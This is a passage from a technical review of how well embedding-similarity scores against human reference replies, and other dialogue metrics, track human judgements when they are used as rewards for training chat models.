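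*BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) compared translations that kept the sentiment of a post with translations that seriously distorted it. For posts translated from Arabic and Spanish, the average BERTScore differed by only 8 points out of 100. Nonsense translations scored far lower, so the metric caught gross failures, but it gave a word that reverses the sentiment of a sentence no more weight than any other word.

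### Length

Length can change the cosine between embeddings even when the content is the same. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 long Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and averaged the cosine over all pairs. They separately measured random pairs of comments at their natural lengths.

| Encoder | First 10 words | First 150 words | Random pairs, natural length |
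|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, mean-pooled | 0.904 | 0.968 | 0.924 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.520 |
| mpnet | 0.125 to 0.151 at every length | | 0.111 |

BGE, unlike DeBERTa-v3, was trained for sentence similarity, so such training doesn't always prevent the effect. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found that any correlation with length was too weak to change cosines materially in the encoder it tested. This and the mpnet result suggest that the size of the problem depends on the encoder. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) disputes the cause, arguing that long texts become alike mainly because their content shifts from sentence to sentence and averaging blurs it.

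Liu and Shu lengthened both texts in each pair, but a similarity reward compares replies of different lengths with one fixed reference. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) comes closer to this case, reporting that repeating only one of two texts several times can raise their similarity. Repeating both "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" a hundred times raised their cosine similarity from 0.06 to 0.42, though the repetition added no information.

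### Crowded vectors and texts close to everything

The last column of the table shows how close together an encoder's vectors can be. Researchers often describe such vectors as lying in a narrow cone, so that any two point in much the same direction. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), a survey, also covers the competing view that the vectors have all shifted in one shared direction rather than forming a cone. In Liu and Shu's data, a single direction accounted for 99.9% of the average similarity between DeBERTa vectors. The vectors of longer comments lay closer to that direction, which explains the effect of length.

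A common remedy is to subtract the average vector from every embedding before computing cosines. Liu and Shu found that this replaced one length effect with another. With DeBERTa, the average similarity after subtraction was 0.34 at ten words, 0.03 at forty and 0.32 at 150. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) attributes the problem to a few dimensions with oversized values and finds that measures based on the rank order of the coordinates do better than cosine on encoders whose vectors are crowded together. Contrastive training also spreads the vectors out, but *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that an even spread doesn't help with every task.

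Some texts are close to very many others even when the average similarity is low. These points, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of far more points than one would expect. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) credits Radovanović and colleagues with first describing them. In an image search with 25,000 queries, *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) found one picture that was the top result for 102 queries, only 0.4% of the total, so a single natural hub did limited damage there.

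The equivalent in dialogue would be a reply such as "Sounds good, let me know how it goes", which is moderately close to many references. It could score higher than a specific and sensible reply that makes a different point from the reference. Sai and colleagues found that scores did not drop enough for stock replies such as "ok", "thanks" or "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" on any of the metrics they tested on dialogue, including those that also use the context.

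### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, make the more basic criticism that the cosine between two embeddings can change while the model's predictions stay the same. They study linear models of the kind used to recommend films. These models learn a vector for each user and each film, and predict with the dot product of the two. Training does not use cosine. For example, if a user has the vector (2, 1) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user becomes (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8.

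Whether training settles on one of these versions depends on regularization, the penalty that keeps a model's numbers small. If matrix A produces the user vectors and matrix B contains the item vectors, the model's predictions depend only on the product ABᵀ. For any diagonal matrix D that has an inverse,

(AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ

Multiplying A by a diagonal matrix D and B by the inverse of D leaves ABᵀ unchanged, so if training penalizes only the size of ABᵀ, the cosines are arbitrary. When the model has as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes the cosine between every two different items 0. Penalizing the user vectors and item vectors separately makes the cosines unique, but not necessarily good measures of similarity.

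The proof therefore covers linear models that train on dot products with a penalty on the product. It doesn't cover sentence encoders trained to maximize the cosine between matching texts, and Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosine as one remedy. They expect similar problems in deep networks but don't prove it. The warning matters more for vectors from models trained only to predict words, such as those in BERTScore. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that, for these vectors, cosine understates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements.

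### Better encoders and joint reading

Training can correct these faults in an encoder, but it can make the encoder worse at other tasks. Deng trained three encoders on PAWS pairs and raised their AUC to between 0.87 and 0.93. Their correlation with human similarity ratings on the standard benchmark then fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.6, and they became worse at recognizing duplicate questions. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) added near-copies with changed meanings to the training of two small encoders, and the quality of their search results fell by about 9%. Its explanation is that a single cosine has to express both topic and structure. Cao instead gives more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation, which improved results on negation tests without retraining the encoder. But Cao uses these weights only for tasks where negation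 matters and the ordinary embedding elsewhere, while a reward has to score negation and other content in the same reply.

Alternatively, one model can read both texts together and compare them word by word before producing a score. Deng put two sentences into a language model at once and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state after the last word. As a control, he replaced the second sentence with a random one, and the AUC fell back to about 0.5.

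| Method, on PAWS pairs with equal word overlap | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cosine between sentence embeddings | mostly 0.55–0.65 |
| Best-match cosines between tokens, as in BERTScore | 0.62–0.71 |
| Joint reading, models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | 0.90–0.96 |
| BGE rerankers, which read both texts | 0.89–0.94 |
| MS MARCO and Jina rerankers, which also read both texts | 0.55–0.64 |

The last row shows that reading two texts together is not enough. The MS MARCO and Jina models are rerankers, which put search results in order. They were trained to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, not whether two texts mean the same thing. Frias got similarly disappointing results from a model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Its AUC was 0.83 on his first set of altered instructions and 0.53 on a set written separately.

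Joint reading takes a search engine a lot of computation, because the model has to run again for every query and document. It is more practical as a reward, because each reply is compared with only one reference, so 16 replies take 16 runs. The model also doesn't have to be large. Deng trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate the scores of three larger ones, then used it to choose between FAQ entries with nearly the same wording. Its first choice was correct 88% of the time, compared with 47% for cosine similarity. Chat replies are a harder test, because they may agree with a reference on one point and differ on three others.

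## How closely similarity scores follow human ratings of dialogue

Many of the tests so far used sentences that researchers had altered to expose a particular fault. To find out how much such faults matter in the replies that dialogue models write, researchers compare similarity scores with human ratings of those replies. Liu and colleagues, whose paper contains the example about John's evening, ran a broad comparison of this kind in 2016. As far as they knew, no one had previously checked any of these metrics except BLEU against ratings of dialogue.

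### The 2016 study

Half of the conversations came from Twitter and half from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, where people help one another with the Ubuntu operating system. Each context had five replies of very different quality: a random line from elsewhere in the collection, two existing messages picked by retrieval models, one message generated by a neural network, and one written by a human annotator.

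Liu and colleagues measured how well each volunteer agreed with the others using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They excluded two of the 25 volunteers, whose kappas were below 0.2. The ratings of the other 23 gave these Spearman correlations with the scores:

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
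| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-2 (single words and pairs) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 (up to four words) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms and word stems) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Half the raters against the other half | about 0.95 | about 0.95 |

On Twitter, the three embedding scores, BLEU-2 and BLEU-4 had weak but statistically significant correlations with the human ratings. On Ubuntu, no score correlated significantly with the ratings.

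These correlations are imprecise because each rests on only 100 replies. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval on Twitter runs from about 0.03 to 0.40 for the embedding average and from 0.17 to 0.52 for BLEU-2. The intervals overlap so much that the study doesn't show BLEU-2 tracks human ratings better than the embedding average. On Ubuntu, the interval for greedy matching runs from about −0.15 to 0.25, so the true correlation there could be as high as the weak one on Twitter.

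There are other reasons to doubt BLEU's lead. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words from the Twitter replies, which hardly changes their meaning, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU-4 was practically zero for all but four replies. It correlated with the ratings only because of smoothing, a small correction that gives a little credit for matches of one or two words when there are no matches of longer phrases. BLEU also favored replies close to the reference in length. These had an average BLEU-1 of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the rest, although people rated the two groups about equally. The embedding average did better here, with no significant difference between the groups.

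In one Twitter conversation, for example, somebody asks how many people a stadium can hold and gets an answer. The reference reply thanks the other person for the information and wishes them a great evening. People rated the reply "makes sense. thanks!" highly, but it got low scores from BLEU-1 and all the embedding metrics because the reference gives thanks in different words. Liu and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the important words.

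In the other conversation, someone who has "never felt more sad" warns a friend that it is a long story and thanks them for caring. In the reference reply, the friend says they have all day to listen and adds "youre welcome". The reply "i know, i'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" is absurd here, and people rated it poorly, but its embedding scores were high. This is probably because both replies contain the common word "i", and because "happy" and "welcome" have similar vectors.

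Liu and colleagues conclude that these embedding scores can be read as measuring how on-topic a reply is compared with the reference. They didn't test this interpretation separately, but it fits the earlier evidence that embeddings represent the topic of a text better than the claims it contains about that topic.

They offer two explanations for the Ubuntu result. Correct answers on Ubuntu contain technical words that the models rarely produced, and good answers may also vary more than on Twitter. A third possibility is that the raters couldn't judge technical conversations, but Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) provide some evidence against it in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*. They asked people to pick the real next message out of five; the other four were random messages from the same collection.

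Online workers with little or no knowledge of Ubuntu picked the right message 53% of the time in Ubuntu conversations, compared with 74% in Twitter conversations. Eight computer science students who knew the technical terms picked correctly 84% of the time in the Ubuntu conversations. Liu and colleagues also recruited their raters from a computer science department, and these raters agreed closely with one another. Their Ubuntu ratings were therefore probably sound, but the similarity scores did not follow them.

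The study used fixed word vectors, a single reference per context and models that later ones soon surpassed. Better vectors might have raised the correlations, and Liu and colleagues thought that embeddings of whole sentences were the most promising direction. But the weak models probably made the metrics' task easier. A random line and a human answer usually differ greatly in quality, and telling them apart should be easier than ranking several plausible replies.

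### Why a weak score can still separate systems

The embedding scores barely correlated with human ratings of single replies, but they still differed between whole systems. On Twitter, the embedding average was 0.53 for a simple retrieval model and 0.60 for a neural one, each with a margin of error of 0.002.

The margin is narrow because each figure is an average over many replies. Suppose that one system's replies score 0.60 on average and another's 0.58, and that single replies in both vary around the average with a standard deviation, s, of 0.15. If we draw one reply from each system at random, the first system's reply scores higher only about 54% of the time. For averages over n replies from each system,

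standard error of the difference = s × √(2/n)

With 10,000 replies from each system, the standard error of the difference is about 0.002. The difference of 0.02 is more than nine standard errors, so there is practically no doubt that the first system scores higher. It may score higher because it writes better replies, or just because its replies are more typical of the collection.

Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, compared 23 metrics with human ratings from ten dialogue datasets, both for single replies and for whole systems. Correlations were often much higher when scores were averaged for each system. On a dataset with five systems, BERTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.33 with ratings of single replies and 0.90 with ratings of the systems. The pattern also appears in metrics that use no reference reply. FlowScore, which models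 how information develops over a conversation, had a correlation of 0.14 on single conversations and 0.90 across 20 systems.

A high correlation across systems can arise by chance when there are only a few systems. Five systems can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those give a correlation of at least 0.90, so about one of 23 metrics should reach 0.90 by chance. Two of the collections contain only two systems each, so the correlation is 1 if the metric ranks the better system first and −1 if it does not. BERTScore's correlation was −1 on one of these collections and 1 on the other.

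Averaging also doesn't remove every error. If a metric favours the style of one system, for instance, that system's average score will still be too high. The largest collection with references, from a competition called DSTC6, contains 40,000 replies by 11 systems to customers' messages on Twitter. BERTScore followed the ratings of single replies there better than any other metric, but the Spearman correlation between the systems' average scores and their average ratings was only 0.27, which wasn't significant.

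A GRPO reward has to rank single replies from one model, so it can't rely on such averages. These replies will usually be closer in quality than the five in the 2016 study, and correlations tend to fall when the items are more alike. The correlations may therefore be lower here than the figures of about 0.2 on Twitter.

### Later metrics and better dialogue models

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether newer metrics follow the ratings of single replies more closely. One is BERTScore, which appeared after the 2016 study. Other metrics use only the conversation and the reply. USR combines scores for fluency, relevance and the use of given facts. GRADE models how the topic moves from the conversation to the reply. DEB was trained on Reddit conversations, then on relevant replies and deliberately misleading ones.

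These are the Spearman correlations on the six collections that include references. An asterisk marks a value that isn't significant.

| Collection | METEOR | BERTScore | USR | GRADE | DEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| PersonaChat | 0.27 | 0.12* | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| DailyDialog | 0.01* | 0.10* | 0.06* | 0.25 | 0.36 |
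| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.06* | 0.03* | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| DSTC6 (Twitter) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Values can be compared within a row, because every metric scored the same replies against the same ratings, but not within a column, because each collection has its own conversations, systems and raters.

On DSTC6, the two reference-matching metrics, METEOR and BERTScore, both beat all three metrics that ignore the reference. On ConvAI2, DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues, at least two of those three did clearly better than METEOR and BERTScore. Yeh and colleagues attribute this difference to the dialogue models. The systems in DSTC6 were simple and often wrote irrelevant replies, which share few words with any sensible reference. Stronger models wrote the replies in the other three collections, and a metric must consider the conversation to rank them.

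The metrics without references also had an advantage, since most metrics did best on the data their developers had tested them on. USR had been trained on TopicalChat, and GRADE's developers had collected the ratings for ConvAI2, DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues. The average of all the metrics did better than any single metric on TopicalChat and PersonaChat, but on DailyDialog it reached only 0.15, far below DEB's 0.36.

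*RADE* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) collected new ratings for replies by newer models such as BlenderBot, using conversations from the same Twitter collection as DSTC6 and from two other collections. These ratings can be used to check the explanation about stronger models.

| Score (Spearman) | Twitter | EmpatheticDialogues | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
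| BLEURT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| GRADE, no reference | 0.43 | 0.57 | about 0 |
| UniEval, no reference | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

On Twitter, BERTScore and GRADE now rank in the opposite order from what Yeh and colleagues found, as expected if their explanation is right. But the raters and their instructions also differed, so the reversal could have other causes. BLEURT, which compares reply and reference using a model trained on human ratings, did slightly better than before. The table also shows how unreliable metrics without references can be, since GRADE was the best of the five on EmpatheticDialogues but useless on PersonaChat.

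The raters in this study saw the reference and its score next to each reply. This may have led them to favour replies like the reference and so helped similarity metrics. UniEval, which rates a reply on several qualities, still did better than BERTScore on all three collections.

The practical difference is smaller than these correlations suggest. Shi and colleagues also report Kendall's coefficient, the share of reply pairs that a score puts in the same order as the raters minus the share it puts in the opposite order. On EmpatheticDialogues it was 0.17 for BERTScore, 0.29 for UniEval and 0.40 for GRADE. Ignoring ties, they ordered about 59%, 64% and 70% of pairs as the raters did. In most pairs, the two replies answer different contexts, so these percentages do not measure the same thing as the preference agreement that researchers report on assistant tasks.

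### Replies unlike the reference

A correlation over a whole collection of replies doesn't show where a similarity score fails. *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space with Next Sentence Prediction* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) split replies into two sets by how many words they share with the reference. One set contained the 200 replies with the highest BLEU-1 scores, and the other contained 600 replies with scores below 0.2. Three annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5 for appropriateness and coherence.

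All 200 replies in the first set got good ratings. This is evidence for similarity scores, since it suggests that in everyday chat a reply that closely matches the human one is rarely bad. No existing metric correlated significantly with the ratings within this set, but the ratings varied so little that there was hardly anything to predict.

In the second set, 400 replies were good and 200 were not. These round numbers suggest that the researchers chose the balance, so it doesn't measure how often a reply far from the reference is good, though good ones are evidently easy to find. For example, one person asks, "Do you like the outdoors?" The reference reply mentions taking the dogs hiking and asks what the other person does for fun. Annotators gave "I do. I love to hike" the top rating of 5, while BERTScore, converted to the same scale, gave it only 1.66.

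The table gives the Spearman correlations for the second set.

| Score | DailyDialog | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| Vector extrema | −0.35 | −0.04 |
| Greedy matching | −0.14 | 0.01 |
| Embedding average | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.26 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| MDD-Eval, no reference | 0.62 | 0.26 |

A negative correlation means that people tended to prefer replies that scored as less similar to the reference. On DailyDialog, all three embedding scores from the 2016 study correlated negatively with human ratings. BERTScore's correlation was positive but still weak.

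A high similarity score is therefore much more informative than a low one. This matters for training because in many GRPO groups no reply will be close to the reference. The score then ranks replies like those in the second set, where its ranking is only weakly related to quality and may even be reversed.

### LLM judges of dialogue

More recent studies often use LLM judges that read the conversation and rate the reply. Zhang and Traum (2026) compared such judges with word-overlap scores in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, which re-examined LAPDOG, a system that retrieves short stories to add detail to a chatbot's persona (the character it plays). LAPDOG's developers had trained and evaluated it with BLEU, ROUGE-L and a word-overlap F1. When Zhang and Traum repeated the original experiment, LAPDOG again beat a version without stories, with a ROUGE-L of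 15.80 against 15.16.

They also found that LAPDOG's code dropped some lines from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker, so even the human reply could be incoherent in the context the model received. A reference-matching metric can't detect this because it doesn't take the context as input.

Zhang and Traum retrained both versions on the intact conversations. Two people and two language models, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, then rated and ranked the replies, including those written by people, without knowing where they came from. The language models' ratings agreed closely with the human ratings, and both diverged from the overlap scores. The test used only 20 dialogues and two human raters, one of whom was Traum. It also didn't include BERTScore or sentence embeddings, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

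The highest correlations come from *MultiTalk* (2026), a study of spoken conversations between several people. It compared two judges' scores with human ratings of 100 samples, 20 from each of five speech models. On three groups of criteria, the Spearman correlations were 0.85 to 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.73 to 0.77 for Qwen3.5-27B.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.24 for BERTScore on Twitter, because the conversations, criteria and models all differ, and the speech-model study tested no similarity score on the same samples. If some of the five speech models were much better than others, a judge could also reach a high correlation largely by recognizing which model produced each reply. Zhang and Traum's comparison of judges and overlap scores is fairer, because both were applied to the same replies.

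LLM judges also make consistent errors. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) lists biases reported in earlier research: judges' scores depend on the order of the replies, and are higher for longer replies and for text from the judge's own model. The paper compares judges' scores with participants' reports of how successful their conversation was, instead of the usual ratings from outsiders. These reports may better reflect whether the conversation helped the participants.

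A judge used as a reward must be able to rank several acceptable replies, and a high correlation with human ratings doesn't guarantee that it can. *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models are good at recognizing bad replies, including ones that borrow words from the conversation to look relevant, but have trouble telling several plausible replies apart. It recommends combining a large model's judgement with the score of a small model trained on how well replies fit their contexts. As a policy improves, more of the replies in each group will be plausible, so the judge will have to tell plausible replies apart more often.

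## Why closeness to a human reply is not helpfulness

Better encoders might raise the weak correlations between similarity scores and human ratings. But the two would still disagree in places even if an encoder captured meaning perfectly. A similarity score ranks replies exactly as helpfulness does only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The reference is itself helpful.
2. Every helpful reply lies near the reference.
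3. Every reply near the reference is helpful.
4. A reply that is better than the reference scores higher than the reference.

"Near" here means nearer than any unhelpful reply. A score that fails these conditions can still be useful, for instance to tell a human answer from a random line. The conditions almost hold in some exchanges. If someone asks when the last train leaves, there is one correct time and few ways to give it, whereas ordinary conversation allows many more good replies. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to work better in systems where a separate planner decides what to say and the language model only puts it into words, but they had not tested this.

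### What people say in the references

Most everyday conversations are not recorded, and privacy rules limit research on text messages, as Kim, Hessel and colleagues point out in *SODA* (2022). Researchers therefore take dialogues from film subtitles, Twitter, Reddit and websites where learners practise English (the source of DailyDialog). They also pay pairs of people to chat, as in PersonaChat, where each person plays an assigned character. The Ubuntu conversations and the customer-service messages on Twitter contain attempts to solve someone's problem, but in most of the other material people are joking, arguing or keeping a chat going. If a character in a thriller says "I can't sleep" and another replies "Nobody sleeps in this house", any advice about sleep will get a low score for similarity to that reply.

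Some datasets contain mostly sensible replies. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to rate replies to 100 DailyDialog contexts. The workers rated 95% of the original replies as appropriate or very appropriate. Twitter exchanges were rated much lower in *ΔBLEU*, the paper that introduced the deltaBLEU metric. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) had three people rate each of about 33,000 randomly chosen exchanges from 1 to 5, and only 4,232, about 13%, averaged 4 or more. The two studies used different instructions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

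Outsiders may underrate replies between people who know each other or share a joke. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a dialogue model trained on Reddit, mentions a judge who protested that the meme "I was today years old when I realized this" did not seem human-like. That reply may have suited its first reader, but using it as a reference would reward a model for repeating the meme to people who may not recognize it.

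Appropriate replies can also do little to help. In one DailyDialog exchange, a restaurant customer asks for the check, and the reference reply is "ok, how was everything?" This is a normal thing for a waiter to say, but it doesn't bring the customer any closer to paying.

Experts can write better references than the replies from *SODA*'s sources and Twitter. *HoWToBench* (2026), a writing benchmark, gives an LLM judge references written by human experts. It concludes that the judge agrees better with people when it has these references than when it has model-written ones, but its results are less clear. Human references gave the highest correlation in two of the six combinations of judge and scoring method, and references from one of three language models gave the highest in the other four.

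### Good replies far from the reference

A single context can have many good replies, which dialogue researchers call the one-to-many problem. In the cinema exchange, the reference reply turns down John's suggestion ("Nah, I hate that stuff") and the model's reply accepts it ("Oh sure!"). Both are good replies, but they have opposite meanings, so an accurate measure of meaning can't rate them as similar.

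A better encoder would make this problem worse. An encoder that barely distinguishes yes from no might give "Oh sure!" a fair score because both replies are about plans for the evening, while a better one would score it lower. The lower score is right when a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her tablets, because yes and no can't both be correct, but it is wrong for John's question, which either answer would suit. Whether contradicting the reference is a mistake depends on the context, which the score doesn't use.

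Good replies can differ without contradicting each other. Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, collected five replies to each of 600 DailyDialog contexts, using a different language model for each reply and correcting bad ones by hand. In one context, a man tells his fiancée that the airline is offering them discount tickets for a honeymoon in a place he hasn't named yet. The five replies guess the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. They share few words, but several would probably have similar embeddings, since people write about Fiji and the Maldives in similar ways.

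Embeddings help less when the replies do different things. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a caller who tells a 911 operator that she wants to report a break-in. The reference reply is "When was this break-in?" The operator could just as well ask whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still in the house, or say "I will send someone right away." These alternatives are all about the break-in, but none paraphrases the reference.

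The same study shows how much this can distort a comparison between systems. Gupta and colleagues scored newly written human replies and the replies of four dialogue models against the single original reference. The human replies had an average BLEU-2 of 0.051, lower than three of the four models, which scored between 0.052 and 0.066. Their vector extrema score, 0.48, was also lower than those of the same three models. The human replies scored low because they differed from the original reply, even though workers had rated 92% of a sample of them as appropriate or very appropriate.

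### Close replies that do not help

A harmful reply can score as close to the reference if the encoder fails to detect a "not" or a wrong number. Such cases seem fairly rare in everyday chat, since people gave good ratings to all 200 replies with the most word overlap in the study that sorted replies by BLEU-1.

Even with a perfect encoder, similarity would fail in another way, because the value of a reply can depend on who gives it. If a 911 operator says "I will send someone right away", help is on its way, but if a chatbot with no connection to the emergency services says the same words, the caller may wait for help that nobody has sent. Someone who asks a forum about knee surgery may learn a lot from "I had it last year and was back at work in six weeks", but the sentence is false if a language model writes it, because the model has never had surgery. Both machine replies would get a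 similarity of 1 because they exactly match a helpful human reply.

This matters most for references that contain promises or personal experience, which are common in conversations between people. A reference that explains how to restart a router is just as useful when it comes from a machine.

### Replies better than the reference

Similarity scores also set a ceiling on quality. For a cosine,

cos(y, y\*) ≤ 1 = cos(y\*, y\*)

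for every reply y, so no reply can score higher than a copy of the reference. If a reply is better because it adds or changes something, the difference can only leave its score the same or lower it. The fourth condition can therefore hold only where no better reply exists. One variant from the Italian exam experiments, which subtracts the similarity to an average text, can score a reply above a copy of the reference. But the bonus goes to less typical texts, which aren't necessarily more helpful.

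Suppose a visitor asks when a museum opens, and the reference is "The museum opens at ten." A model replies, "The museum opens at ten, and entry is free before noon if you book online." If the added detail is true, the model's reply is a better answer than the reference. Suppose its cosine similarity to the reference is 0.80. The table shows the reply's advantage in two GRPO groups.

| Cosines of the other three replies | Advantage of the better answer |
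|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | −1.72 |

Training reinforces the better answer while the other replies are poor, but makes it less probable once they are near-copies of the reference. The ceiling therefore does little harm to a weak model and more harm to one that has learned to match its references.

The harm from scoring replies by their similarity to a human reply also depends on how often replies are better than that reference. For *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had people write a new reply to each of 60 contexts from Topical-Chat, where people discuss given facts, and 60 from PersonaChat. Dialogue researchers then rated the new and original replies for overall quality from 1 to 5, with three ratings per reply. The new replies averaged 4.80 in both collections, while the originals averaged 4.25 in Topical-Chat and 4.36 in PersonaChat. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest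 that the new writers knew raters would judge each reply separately, whereas the original writers cared more about the conversation as a whole. The originals may therefore have served their conversations better than their ratings suggest. Still, it was clearly possible to write replies that rated higher than the originals, though no dialogue model in the study came close to doing so, and the best averaged 3.47.

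Later models have sometimes written better replies than the human references. Kim and colleagues trained a chat model called COSMO on 1.5 million conversations written by GPT-3.5, and raters preferred its replies to the human ones in DailyDialog, even though COSMO was not trained on that dataset. Raters also judged the GPT-3.5 conversations better than DailyDialog's on all six criteria, including natural flow and specificity.

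Reference-based metrics can rank a better system lower, as has happened in summarization. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of text metrics, describes work by Goyal and colleagues in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries, but reference-based metrics correlated inversely with these preferences.

### Scoring against several references

The standard answer to the one-to-many problem is to collect more references. Gupta and colleagues paid online workers to write four different replies to each of the 6,740 contexts in DailyDialog's test set, giving each context five references with the original. A reply's score is its similarity to the closest one:

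score(y, R) = max over r in R of d(y, r)

where R is the set of references and d is any similarity measure. They then took 100 contexts and five replies to each, four from dialogue models and one from a person. Five workers rated the appropriateness of each reply from 1 to 5. These are the Spearman correlations between the scores and the ratings:

| Score | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
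| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Embedding average | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Greedy matching | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Skip-Thought (sentence encoder) | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| GenSen (sentence encoder) | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Every score improved, which is good evidence that missing references cause part of the disagreement between the scores and people. But even the highest correlation, 0.28, is weak. With 500 replies, its approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.20 to 0.36. The encoders are also old, so the table doesn't show how well a current encoder would do with five references.

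The restaurant exchange shows where the improvement comes from. One model answered the request for the check with "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you". People gave this reply the top rating, but its vector extrema score against "ok, how was everything?" was only 0.55. Adding new references, including "i'll get it right away" and "i'll be right back with it", raised the score to 0.87.

### Why the closest reference should count

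The maximum treats different good replies fairly because a reply has to match only one of them. An average over the references would require it to resemble all of them at once. Suppose the cinema exchange has two references, the refusal and the acceptance, and three models reply to John with these invented cosines:

| Reply | To the refusal | To the acceptance | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
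| "No, let's go for a run." | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "Yes, let's see the Turing film." | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "Maybe, what were you thinking of?" | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The two definite answers score higher by maximum cosine, while the vague one scores higher by mean cosine. More references would make the mean even less fair, because a reply with a cosine of 0.90 to one of five references and 0.30 to the other four averages only 0.42.

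If every embedding has length 1, the cosine is just the dot product, and the mean over n references becomes

(1/n) × Σᵢ (y · rᵢ) = y · r̄

where r̄ is the average of the reference vectors. Averaging the scores is therefore the same as comparing the reply with a single average reference. That average can lie between yes and no, where there may be no sensible reply at all.

Taking the maximum doesn't entirely remove the advantage of replies near the middle, because a vague reply can still outscore a good one that is unlike any of the references. In the DialoGPT paper, the model scored higher than people did. The test used 2,208 Reddit contexts with at least six human replies each, taking five as references and scoring the sixth as if a model had written it. The human replies got a BLEU-2 of 12.4%, while DialoGPT got 19.2% with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable reply. Zhang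 and colleagues argue that this happens because a well-trained model's replies tend to lie near the "geometric center" of all possible replies, closer to the references than another person's reply is.

BLEU can match each word or phrase in a reply to a different reference. With both cinema replies as references, "Nah, heard the film about Turing is out!" consists almost entirely of matching phrases, although it says no and then gives a reason to say yes. A maximum over whole-reply cosines doesn't combine references in this way, because each cosine compares the reply with a single reference.

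Zhang and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of replies to 2,000 contexts from a second Reddit test set, which had several references per context. Three judges assessed each pair. To avoid bland answers, one version of DialoGPT, called MMI, wrote 16 replies and kept the one from which a second model could best reconstruct the user's message. The last column combines the judges' preferences for informativeness.

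| Replies | BLEU-2 | METEOR | Order by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, beam search | 21.8% | 10.7% | 4 |
| Human | 17.9% | 10.6% | 2 |
| DialoGPT, ordinary | 17.0% | 9.8% | 3 |
| DialoGPT, MMI | 15.7% | 11.2% | 1 |

BLEU-2 ranked the judges' favourite last and their least favourite first. METEOR ranked the favourite first but still placed beam search above the human replies. Even with several references, BLEU did not reward informative replies. Both scores are based on word overlap, so scores based on embeddings might have done better.

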